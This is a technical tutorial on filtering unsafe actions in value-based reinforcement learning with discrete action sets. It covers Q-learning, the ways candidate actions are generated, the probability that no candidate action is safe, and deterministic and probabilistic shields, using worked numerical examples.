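# Filtering Unsafe Actions in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Action Sets

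## Action values, finite action lists and what "safe" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A value-based agent estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring and takes the action with the highest estimate.

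Trial and error is a bad way to learn which actions wreck equipment or injure people. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) list autonomous driving, human-robot collaboration and energy grids as applications where a failure would be disastrous. Engineers therefore often place a safety filter between the agent and the world, which is any procedure that stops or changes an unsafe action before it takes effect. Filtering is simplest when the agent picks from a finite list, because the filter can check each action and remove the unsafe ones.

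### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

For example, a robot might be in a corridor of three squares: left, middle and right. A charging dock lies beyond the right square, a pit lies directly below the middle square, and a row of empty floor runs above the corridor. The state is the square the robot occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1, falling into the pit earns −1, and either event ends the episode. Every other move earns 0.

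A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, so later rewards count for less. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible policy, the Q-value of moving right is 1 from the right square, 0.9 from the middle square and 0.81 from the left square. The Q-value of moving down from the middle square is −1.

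Under the best policy, the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. Learning algorithms use this relation, which is called the Bellman equation. An agent with the correct values would need no map of the building, because in each square it could compare the values of the four actions and choose the action with the largest.

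### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, finds the values from experience. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it corrects one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate η sets the size of the correction. The quantity r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) is the Bellman target, the value the estimate moves towards. If s′ ends the episode, the target is the reward alone.

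Suppose the robot's estimate for moving right from the middle square is 0.4, its highest estimate for any action in the right square is 1, and η = 0.5. The robot moves right and receives a reward of 0. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the new estimate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Such corrections spread information about a reward backwards to earlier moves. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with three squares in a line, where all estimates start at 0 and η = 1. After the first episode, the move into the goal has a value of 1. After the second, the move before it has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the move before that has a value of 0.81.

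An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate might never discover a better one. The common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps sampling every action in every state and stores the values discretely, as in a table. A safety filter conflicts with the sampling condition because it is meant to stop the agent from sampling certain actions.

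Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning it estimates the values of the best policy even while another policy selects the actions. So the agent can learn from its own random moves, records of an older version of itself, or the logs of a conventional controller.

### Deep Q-networks

A table works for three squares but not when the state is a camera image, since the agent will hardly ever see the same image twice. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network that took raw pixels as input and output value estimates. They trained it on seven Atari 2600 games without adjusting the architecture or the learning algorithm between games. This design became known as the deep Q-network, or DQN.

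A replay buffer helps make the training workable. It stores past transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The network trains on random batches from the buffer instead of only the latest transition. This lets it reuse each transition many times, and the batches are less repetitive than consecutive transitions.

DQN also computes its targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that is refreshed only occasionally. The Bellman target contains the network's own estimates, so without the frozen copy every update would also shift the target, and errors could compound until the estimates diverged. Murphy calls the frozen copy a heuristic. He attributes the instability to the combination of approximate values, targets built from estimates, and off-policy data, and reports a 2024 proof that learning can converge despite all three if the network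 is wide enough and its design keeps its inputs and final weights within bounds.

Another weakness is that when several estimates contain random error, the maximum is probably too large. In Murphy's example, one branch leads to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1, yet the agent tends to favour that branch because some of those actions look good by chance. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to select the action and the other to evaluate it.

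### Why a finite list makes the maximum easy

Q-learning takes a maximum over actions twice, once to choose an action and once to compute the target. This is trivial when the list of actions is finite. For example, a DQN for an Atari game outputs one number for each joystick move, and the program finds the largest.

Continuous controls, such as a steering angle or the torque on a joint, have no finite list of actions to scan, so the agent would have to search a complicated function for its maximum at every decision and for every training example. Murphy describes several ways to avoid this. One is to train a second network to predict the best action. Another is to sample actions, keep the better ones and sample again near them. A third is to divide each control into a limited number of settings, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Seven joints with ten settings each give ten million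 possible actions.

A finite list also makes filtering easy, because the program can check every action for safety, treat the value of each one that fails as minus infinity, and take the maximum as before. With a continuous range, the safe actions may form an irregular region that is hard to describe and even harder to search.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use "safe" for requirements of very different strength. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, three of which matter most here.

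The strictest definition of "safe" requires that the system never enter an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues write this with a cost c(s, a) and a threshold ξ, requiring c(s, a) ≤ ξ with probability 1 at every step. If the pit has cost 1, every other square has cost 0 and the threshold is 0, the robot must never fall in.

A weaker requirement bounds the probability of failure over a whole episode:

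P( the system enters an unsafe state at any step ) ≤ δ

The words "at any step" matter because small risks accumulate. If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, an episode of 1,000 steps ends in failure about 63% of the time.

The third meaning is a limit on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost to undesirable events and requires the total, averaged over many episodes and usually discounted, to stay below the limit. This is the most common formulation in the research literature, largely because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

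The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode also keeps the probability of failure at or below 1%, as Wachi and colleagues show. A budget of one unsafe step per episode gives no such protection, since a robot that falls into the pit in every episode still meets it. Whether the budget or the probability bound is stricter therefore depends on the limit the designer picks. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the cumulative budget as the more lenient requirement, as it is in the robot example. But a vehicle that leaves its lane in one episode out of 100, and then stays out for 50 steps, satisfies a 1% probability bound while averaging half an unsafe step per episode, far over a budget of 0.01. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards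 Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise conclude that a suitable cost can make a budget imply a probability bound, but that the two are not equivalent.

Methods also differ in when the safety requirement applies. Many are designed to satisfy it only after learning has converged, and Wachi and colleagues find that most methods built on cumulative costs belong to this group. Methods built on a rule for each step are more often designed to be safe during training as well, though the division is not absolute. For example, the algorithm of Mestres and colleagues adjusts a policy directly, without a filter, and limits the constraint violation throughout training with high probability. They used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, though some of the assumptions behind the guarantee did not hold in those experiments. They also make the fair criticism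 that filters can keep a system safe without directly solving the problem of finding the best safe policy.

### Why a penalty is not enough

The robot already receives −1 for falling into the pit, but this penalty does not guarantee any of the three requirements during training.

The agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. If all estimates start at 0, nothing distinguishes "down" from the other moves in the middle square until the robot has fallen. With η = 0.5, the first fall lowers the estimate to −0.5 and the second to −0.75. The first fall already breaks the hard rule, and the size of the penalty does not guarantee any limit on the number of falls.

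Exploration can still make the agent take unsafe actions after it has learned the correct values. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the robot steps into the pit on 2.5% of its visits to the middle square, which makes at least one fall 92% likely over 100 visits. A larger penalty does not reduce this risk, because exploratory actions are chosen at random, regardless of their values. The same problem occurs in cliff walking, a standard textbook exercise where each step earns a reward of −1 and a fall earns −100. A Q-learning agent learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and its random moves still sometimes take it over the cliff.

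Even without exploration, an agent penalized for failure may still choose a risky action if its expected return is higher. Suppose the floor slopes, so that moving right from the middle square ends in the pit 5% of the time. That move is now worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.805. A detour through the upper row avoids the slope but takes four moves instead of two, and is worth about 0.73. The best policy for this reward therefore crosses the slope. The detour is better only if the penalty exceeds about 2.5, a threshold the designer could not work out without already knowing the risk.

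Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written reward may overlook a detail that the agent then exploits, that a trained policy may fail in states unlike those in its training, and that an agent may learn to act safely while ignoring its task. They still consider penalties useful where unsafe actions do no serious damage, because penalties need no explicit model of the system.

### The five steps of a filtered decision

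A filter acts on the choice of action itself, whatever the reward. One decision by an agent with a filter runs as follows.

1. **Make the candidate set.** The agent assembles a finite list of actions, either fixed in advance or drawn afresh for each decision.
2. **Check it.** The filter tests the candidates, using a formal model of the system (a shield) or a learned estimate of future risk (a safety critic).
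3. **Choose by value.** The agent takes the passing candidate with the highest Q-value. If none passes, a fallback action takes its place.
4. **Execute.** The system carries out the action and returns a reward and a new state.
5. **Learn.** The agent updates its estimates, and the designer has to decide whether the maximum in the Bellman target should cover only actions that would pass the check.

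The check in step 2 has to look beyond the next state. A car heading for a wall may not have hit it yet but may already be going too fast to brake in time. A state is viable if some sequence of available actions keeps the system safe from then on, and a filter that enforces a hard rule must pass only actions that are sure to lead to viable states. Krasowski and colleagues allow such a check to reject an action that is in fact safe, but never to pass one that is unsafe.

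Filters can be grouped by how they change the agent's action. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Action replacement lets the agent choose first and, if the choice fails the check, executes a safe action instead, which may be drawn at random from the safe actions or supplied by a backup controller. Action projection replaces a choice that fails the check with the nearest safe action.

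Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which many finite lists lack. For example, it is unclear whether "open the valve" is nearer to "stop the pump" or to "do nothing". Masking and replacement don't need such a measure. When the robot is in the middle square, masking removes "down" and leaves three actions. If the random moves of epsilon-greedy exploration also come from those three, a robot on level floor can explore indefinitely without falling into the pit, so it never learns the value of entering it.

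## How the candidate actions are chosen

The robot in the corridor has four moves, and all four are candidates. A robot arm's motors can apply any torque within a range, so the designer must choose which torques the agent will consider. This choice affects safety as well as reward. The filter can only remove actions from the candidate set, so even a perfect check cannot find a safe action if the set contains none.

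Designers make finite lists of candidate actions in five main ways. They take points from a grid over the control values, draw a random subset of the actions, sample from a network trained to propose good actions, sample from a model of past behaviour, or make small changes to an action the agent prefers. Many systems combine several of these methods.

### Grids over continuous controls

A grid allows each control a few evenly spaced settings and lists every combination, so d controls with k settings each give k^d actions. With five settings per control, there are 25 actions for two controls, 78,125 for seven and about 480 trillion for 21.

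*Q-Learning in Enormous Action Spaces via Amortized Approximate Maximization* (Van de Wiele, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2020) allowed five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) for each of a simulated humanoid's 21 controls, which gives about 4.8 × 10^14 possible actions. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević, 2024) used only three settings per control, but its simulated dog had 38 controls and therefore about 1.35 × 10^18 possible actions.

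A coarse grid is smaller but can miss the safe actions. Suppose a steering control runs from −1 to 1 and only settings between 0.1 and 0.4 avoid an obstacle. A grid of five evenly spaced settings has nothing between 0 and 0.5, so a correct filter rejects every setting. A grid of nine would include 0.25, which is safe, but finer grids quickly become large when there are many controls. On an arm with seven joints, going from five settings per joint to nine raises the number of actions from 78,125 to about 4.8 million.

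Large grids are also a problem for the usual network design, because a DQN has one output for each action, which is impractical for millions of actions. The alternative is a network that takes a state and an action as input and returns a single value. It must run once per candidate, but it can evaluate any action, including one that has never been a candidate before. Tavakoli and colleagues compared the two designs on three-setting grids. On two tasks with small enough grids, both reached similar final performance, and the network with actions as inputs needed less experience. On the larger grids, the DQN ran out of memory or took too long.

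### Fixed lists and redrawn lists

A grid normally stays fixed throughout training, so the agent considers the same actions in every state. The designer can inspect these actions in advance, and a table or a DQN can keep a separate value estimate for each one. But if the grid omits an action, the agent cannot try it at any point in training.

The other approach is to draw a new list at every decision from a proposal distribution, which gives the probability that each possible action becomes a candidate. Over many decisions, the agent can consider any action that has a nonzero probability. But the list for a particular decision may omit the best action or the only safe one. The agent may also act differently on two visits to the same state, even if it always takes the candidate with the highest value.

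Redrawing the list also changes the values that the agent learns, because the maximum in the Bellman target now depends on the draw.

### Random subsets

The simplest proposal distribution gives every action the same probability. Fourati, Aggarwal and Alouini (2024) showed in *Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* that an agent can learn with very few such candidates. Their algorithm replaces both maxima in Q-learning with a maximum over a random subset of the actions. The subset contains about log n of the n possible actions, which with natural logarithms is 7 candidates out of 1,000 actions, or 9 out of 4,096.

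Seven random draws from 1,000 actions include the best one 0.7% of the time. The method can still work because many actions may be nearly as good. If the values are spread evenly over a range, the best of seven random candidates is on average below the maximum by at most one eighth of that range.

Fourati and colleagues also describe a version with memory, which adds to the candidates a few actions that the agent recently chose as best. With discrete states, these are the last two such actions in the same state. With continuous states, the agent rarely sees the same state twice, so the algorithm samples about log n actions remembered from any state. Once the best action in a state stops changing, finding it takes about n / log n decisions on average, or roughly 140 for 1,000 actions, and the memory then lets the agent keep it.

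Fourati and colleagues proved that the version without memory converges, provided that the algorithm draws the subsets for the targets independently and meets the usual conditions on learning rates. The values it converges to satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × max Q(s′, b) ]

where the maximum covers only the actions b in a random list, and the average is over next states and over lists. These are the correct values for an agent that will always face random lists of that kind, and they can be far from the ordinary ones. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions in the next state is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Ordinary Q-learning values that state at 1, while an agent with seven random candidates and no memory values it at 0.007. Changing the number of candidates after training therefore makes the learned values wrong for the new conditions.

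On a task of balancing a pendulum on a cart with 1,000 actions, a step took about 0.003 seconds instead of 0.18. On a simulated running robot with 4,096 actions, 100,000 steps took about 2 hours instead of 17. Stochastic DQN reached the best possible average return on the pendulum in fewer steps than ordinary DQN, and their returns on the running robot were comparable. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, stochastic Q-learning collected more reward than every other method tested. Fourati and colleagues suggest that a less accurate maximum might help because the random lists add exploration and because a maximum over fewer noisy estimates is less inflated.

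None of these tasks had a safety filter. A filter makes small random lists riskier, since most of the seven candidates may fail the check. Remembered actions may not help, because an action that was safe in one state can be dangerous in another.

### Learned proposals

Uniform sampling works poorly when good actions are rare, as they usually are when there are many controls. Van de Wiele and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the proposal network, to generate candidate actions for each state. Their algorithm, amortized Q-learning, spreads the work of searching for good actions over all of training, because the results of each search improve the proposals for later ones.

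1. Draw M actions uniformly at random from all possible actions, and N more from the proposal network.
2. Estimate the value of all M + N candidates and find the one with the highest value, a*.
3. Execute a*, or a random action with probability ε.
4. Update the value network as in Q-learning, with the same kind of search replacing the exact maximum in the Bellman target.
5. Train the proposal network to make a* more probable in that state.

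The uniform draws can discover actions that the proposal network currently considers unlikely. The training objective also discourages the network from settling on a single action too soon. The network minimizes

−log μ(a* | s) − λ × H(μ)

where μ(a* | s) is the probability it gives to a*, and H(μ) is the entropy of its distribution, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. The weight λ sets the strength of this second term.

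The proposal network avoids the grid's growth by setting one control at a time, taking into account those it has already set. The humanoid has 21 controls with five settings each, so each proposal requires 105 probabilities rather than one for each of the 480 trillion combinations.

Van de Wiele and colleagues tested amortized Q-learning on 39 simulated control tasks, with 100 learned and 400 uniform candidates per decision. The version with five settings per control had the best average across all tasks, mainly because of differences on tasks with many controls. On the humanoid tasks, a version with only uniform candidates and QT-Opt both largely failed to learn. QT-Opt samples 100 actions, fits a bell curve to the best ten, samples again from that curve and repeats. A version of amortized Q-learning with continuous proposals also failed on the tasks with the most controls, so limiting each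 control to a few settings can make learning easier even though it leaves out some actions.

A second experiment, on two first-person maze tasks, compared a list of 11 hand-picked actions with a list of all 3,528 combinations of turning, moving, jumping, crouching and firing. Amortized Q-learning on the large list, with 100 candidates drawn from a learned distribution and 500 drawn uniformly, achieved the best final score on both tasks. It scored higher than exact Q-learning on either list partly because it found efficient combinations, such as moving forward and sideways at once. Exact Q-learning on the large list also took about ten times as long to run.

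Amortized Q-learning has no safety check, and where a designer adds one affects what the proposal network learns. If the check comes before step 2, a* is the best candidate that passes, so the network learns to propose actions that pass. If the check comes after step 2, the network still learns to propose the highest-valued actions, even when the check rejects them, and safe candidates may become rarer as training continues.

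### Candidates that resemble past behaviour

Some agents must learn entirely from logs, without trying actions themselves. An action missing from the logs is a problem for these agents even if it is harmless, because they have no evidence of its value.

Suppose the operators of a plant never fully opened a certain valve. The value network still estimates that action's value by extrapolating from other actions. If the estimate is too high, the maximum in the Bellman target selects it, and the error spreads to the values of earlier actions. An agent that has only the logs can't correct the estimate by opening the valve and observing a lower reward than expected.

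Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated this with DDPG, an algorithm that handles continuous controls by training a second network to output the best action. In one experiment on a simulated hopping robot, two DDPG agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour soon preferred actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

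Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the candidates to actions that resemble those in the logs. A generative model trained on the logs produces n plausible actions for the current state. A second network adjusts each action by at most Φ in either direction, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value. The Bellman target uses the same kind of candidates. BCQ also keeps two value networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates, which discourages the agent from moving toward unfamiliar states.

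The settings n and Φ determine how far the agent can depart from the logged behaviour. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the agent imitates that behaviour. As n grows and Φ nears the full range of the controls, the method approaches ordinary Q-learning.

BCQ was the only algorithm in the experiments that matched or beat the logged behaviour on every task, although plain imitation did better when all the data came from an expert. When trained on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions, BCQ clearly outperformed that expert. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, with a table of values and an environment without randomness, taking the maximum over only the logged actions gives the best policy that stays within the data, provided the logs also cover the states those actions lead to.

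With a finite action list, the method needs no sampling. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a version that estimates the probability of each action in the logs, divides it by the probability of the most common action, and drops actions whose ratio is below a threshold. For example, if four actions have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, their ratios are 1, 0.5, 0.15 and about 0.02, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps the first two. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation.

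This procedure resembles action masking, but it removes actions that are rare in the logs rather than actions that are dangerous. The candidates will mostly be safe if the logs come from careful operators, but they will include any mistakes that those logs frequently contain. Logs of uneventful operation may contain no emergency stop, in which case the model is unlikely to include one among the candidates when the agent needs it.

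### Small changes to a preferred action

If the agent already has a good action, it can look for better or safer ones nearby by adding random noise to it. This puts many candidates in a small region, where even a narrow band of safe settings may contain several. However, the agent cannot find a better action far away with this method.

Tavakoli and colleagues illustrated the problem with a task that has two continuous controls and two reward peaks, one higher than the other. An agent that sampled only near its current best action settled on the lower peak. When it also sampled uniformly over the whole range, it found the higher peak under all three exploration strategies they tried. The same problem arises in a safety filter when the preferred action lies deep inside an unsafe region, because all the nearby candidates are unsafe too.

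Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, repaired a simulated robot arm's unsafe actions using noisy copies of those actions. A user states the safety rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box", and an ordinary controller proposes an action without regard to the rule. A safety critic scores the proposal. If the score is too low, the filter assembles other candidates and executes the passing candidate closest to the proposal.

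In two of the tasks, moving a block past obstacles and wiping a table, the filter draws 100 noisy copies of the proposed action. In the block-stacking tasks, it adds 100 candidates from a safety actor, a network trained to output the safest action it can, for a total of 200. These added candidates can be far from the proposed action. If no candidate passes, the arm executes the safety actor's average output.

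The method amounts to action projection by sampling, since the filter picks by closeness instead of by Q-value. With camera images as input and a single filter for all the rules, it reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 46% in the block-moving task and from 84% to 72% in the wiping task. When stacking three blocks, the arm picked them up in the required order in 80% of episodes, compared with none without the filter. These figures reflect both mistakes by the critic and steps with no good candidate, so they do not measure the quality of the candidate set alone.

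### How many candidates an agent needs

More candidates bring the agent closer to the true maximum but take more computation. Much of that computation happens during training, because the agent makes one choice per step while each update to its values may require a maximum for hundreds of stored transitions. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore used 1,000 candidates when acting and 100 when computing targets. With batches of 256 transitions, each update still required valuing 25,600 candidates.

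They also found that cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 2 had a negligible effect on final performance, though their more detailed account of the experiment says that more samples did improve it. The algorithm can use so few candidates because it trains networks to predict the best action and stores the best action found so far with each transition. When that transition comes up again, the stored action joins the new candidates, so many small searches add up to a large one. With only two uniform candidates and no learned predictor, performance fell significantly, and the loss grew with the number of controls.

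This result applies to finding high-value actions and does not carry over to finding safe ones. Having no safe candidate is an immediate problem, whereas an agent that misses the best action can take a slightly worse one and search again later.

Discarding poor candidates before fully generating them also saves computation. This helps with diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. A common approach generates N candidate actions and executes the one with the highest value. With 8 candidates and 10 refinement steps each, the policy network computes 80 refinement steps per decision.

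Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, trained a small network to predict the value of the finished action from the initial noise. Their method scores all the noise samples and refines only the best one, which reduces the 80 candidate steps to 10. They applied it to a robot-control model with 3.3 billion parameters, using a scoring network with 20 million. Each training update took 2.5 seconds instead of 11.6. Choosing an action took 335 milliseconds instead of 566 and needed about an eighth of the arithmetic. The success rate matched that of full generation on most of the five tasks tested with this model.

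FASTER discards candidates with low expected reward, regardless of their safety. A safety check added afterwards would have only one finished action to accept or reject, so the agent would lose most of the benefit of having several candidates. To avoid this, the designer would have to keep several candidates or also predict their risk at the noise stage.

### The chance that no candidate is safe

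How many candidates a filter needs depends on how common safe actions are among the proposals. Let p be the share of the proposal distribution that is safe in the current state. One draw is unsafe with probability 1 − p, so if the draws are independent, N of them are all unsafe with probability

(1 − p)^N

Van de Wiele and colleagues use the same formula for the chance of missing the best action, where p is the probability of proposing that action.

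If 10% of proposals are safe and the agent draws 50, the chance that none is safe is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Over 200 decisions, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.00515)^200, or about 64%. The agent needs a fallback action each time it does.

The table gives the same calculation for other values of p. The last column shows how many candidates per step would keep the chance over 200 steps at or below 1%.

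| Safe share of proposals | No safe candidate among 50, per step | At least once in 200 steps | Candidates needed for 1% over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 0.3% | 45 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 64% | 94 |
| 5% | 7.7% | Almost certain | 193 |
| 1% | 60.5% | Almost certain | 985 |

When 10% of proposed actions are safe, less than doubling the number of candidates reduces the risk from 64% to 1%, because each extra candidate multiplies the chance of failure at a given step by 0.9. When safe actions are scarcer, the number of candidates needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of proposed actions that are safe. An alternative to adding candidates is to improve the proposals. A proposal network that raises p from 1% to 10% reduces the number needed by about 890 per step.

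If the check wrongly rejects a fifth of the safe actions, only 8% of proposals are both safe and able to pass, and the chance per step that none of the 50 qualifies rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%.

With uniform proposals, p also tends to shrink as the number of controls grows. Suppose each control must independently stay within a safe range that covers 80% of its settings. The share of actions that are safe is then about 21% with seven controls (0.8^7) and about 0.9% with 21.

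The safe share p also varies from state to state, so using its average can badly understate the failure rate. If p is 19% in half of the states the agent visits and 1% in the other half, the average is 10%, which suggests a failure rate of 0.5% with 50 candidates. The true rate is about 30%, nearly all of it from the states with few safe actions. Those are likely to be the dangerous states, such as a car already close to a wall, so a designer should estimate p there rather than over ordinary operation.

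The calculation for 200 steps assumes an independent draw at each step, but a fixed list is drawn only once. Suppose the designer draws 50 actions at random before training and keeps them. For a particular state with p = 10%, there is still a 0.5% chance that the list contains no safe action. Because the list doesn't change, the result is the same on all 200 visits to that state. The chance of at least one failure over those visits is therefore 0.5% instead of 64%, but if the list fails once, it fails on every visit.

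Similar states usually have similar safe actions, so if a fixed list has no safe action in one state, it tends to have none in the surrounding states either. A redrawn list might include a safe action on a later draw, but a fixed list stays the same. The formula does not apply to a grid, even before training, because the designer chose the settings by a rule, not at random. In the steering example, 15% of the control's range was safe, and five independently drawn settings would have missed it about 44% of the time, while the five-setting grid always misses it.

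## Checking candidates with a model of the system

To reject an action before the agent takes it, a filter has to predict what the action will do. It can do this with a model of the system, which lists the states that each action can lead to, often with their probabilities. The designer adds a safety requirement, such as "never enter the pit", and a program uses the model and the requirement to determine which actions are allowed in each state.

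### The safety function

Krasowski and colleagues write this yes-or-no answer as a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. An action gets a 1 only if every state it might lead to meets the safety requirement and has at least one verified action. An agent that starts in a state with a verified action can therefore keep taking verified actions until the episode ends.

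The function may reject safe actions but must never pass unsafe ones, so the verified actions are normally only some of the safe ones. The model must cover everything the real system could do, so it usually includes outcomes that never happen, and the function may reject a safe action because of them. The model may also treat many real states as one, and the function then rejects an action in all of them if it is unsafe in any. A program with only a few milliseconds per decision may also run out of time before it has checked every action.

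### Building a shield on a small grid

When the number of states is finite, a program can find the verified actions by working backwards from the unsafe states. In the robot's level corridor, the only action this removes is "down" in the middle square. The procedure is less obvious when the corridor slopes.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, and square 5 is a pit. The robot can go left, stay or go right. Squares 1 and 2 are level, while squares 3 and 4 lie on an oily ramp that slopes down to the pit. On the ramp, a robot that tries to go left either climbs one square or slides down one. If it stays or goes right, it always ends up one square further down.

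The program works as follows.

1. Mark the unsafe states, here square 5.
2. Remove every action that can lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

| Square | Actions after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, stay, right | left, stay, right | left, stay, right |
| 2 | left, stay, right | left, stay, right | left, stay |
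| 3 | left, stay, right | none | none |
| 4 | none | none | none |

In round 1, square 4 loses all its actions because each can end in the pit. In round 2, square 3 loses all its actions because each can end in square 4. In round 3, square 2 loses only "right", so the program marks no new square and stops. Squares 1 and 2 are the viable states.

### The original shielding experiments

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. It treats constructing a shield as a game in which the environment may choose any outcome the model allows and the shield must keep the system safe regardless. The viable states are those from which the shield can always win.

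Their requirements can also cover the order and duration of events, which they express in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The model leaves out energy use, but the agent can still learn which water levels use the least energy.

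Alshiekh and colleagues describe a preemptive shield, which masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and a post-posed shield, which replaces unsafe choices afterward. A post-posed shield also works with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield.

An agent can also give a post-posed shield a list of actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the first safe one. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield picks a safe action that is not on it. When a value-based agent ranks all its candidates by Q-value, the shield executes the same action that masking would select.

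They tested shields in four settings, all with agents that learn action values:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot using Q-learning with a table had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. In a 9×9 grid it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps, and in a 15×9 grid it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path.
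- **Driving.** A DQN chose among eight headings to steer a simulated car around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari submarine game, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. A DQN obeyed both rules with the shield and scored about the same as without it.
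- **Water tank.** Agents with and without a shield reached the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner. These agents used Q-learning or SARSA, a related method that learns the values of the policy the agent is actually following.

Each of the grid-world, driving and tank shields took two seconds or less to compute, but the models were simple, and in the grid worlds they were exact. In Seaquest, the DQN received only the screen image. The shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would have to measure them.

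### Probabilistic shields

The shields above reject any action that could lead to an unsafe state, however unlikely that is. Even if the robot slid on the ramp only once in a million attempts, the program would still mark square 3. In a system where every action carries some risk, such a shield would reject them all.

A probabilistic shield instead computes the risk of each action, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

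risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′ that any policy can achieve. The sum is over all possible next states. Computing such probabilities from a model is called probabilistic model checking.

Suppose that an attempt to climb the ramp succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot slides the other 10%. The safest policy on the ramp is always to go left, and a robot that reaches square 2 can stay there forever. The lowest risks V₃ and V₄ from squares 3 and 4 therefore satisfy

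V₃ = 0.1 × V₄ and V₄ = 0.9 × V₃ + 0.1

which gives V₄ ≈ 0.110 and V₃ ≈ 0.011. The risks of the individual actions are then:

| Square | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

An absolute threshold sets the same limit in every state. With a limit of 5%, the shield allows all three actions in square 2, only "left" in square 3, and none in square 4, so the agent needs a fallback action there.

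A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one in the same state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) allows an action if δ × risk(s, a) is no greater than the lowest risk available, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always leaves at least one action, so in square 4 it allows "left" despite the 11% risk. But in square 2 the lowest risk is zero, so it rejects "right", whose risk is only 1.1%.

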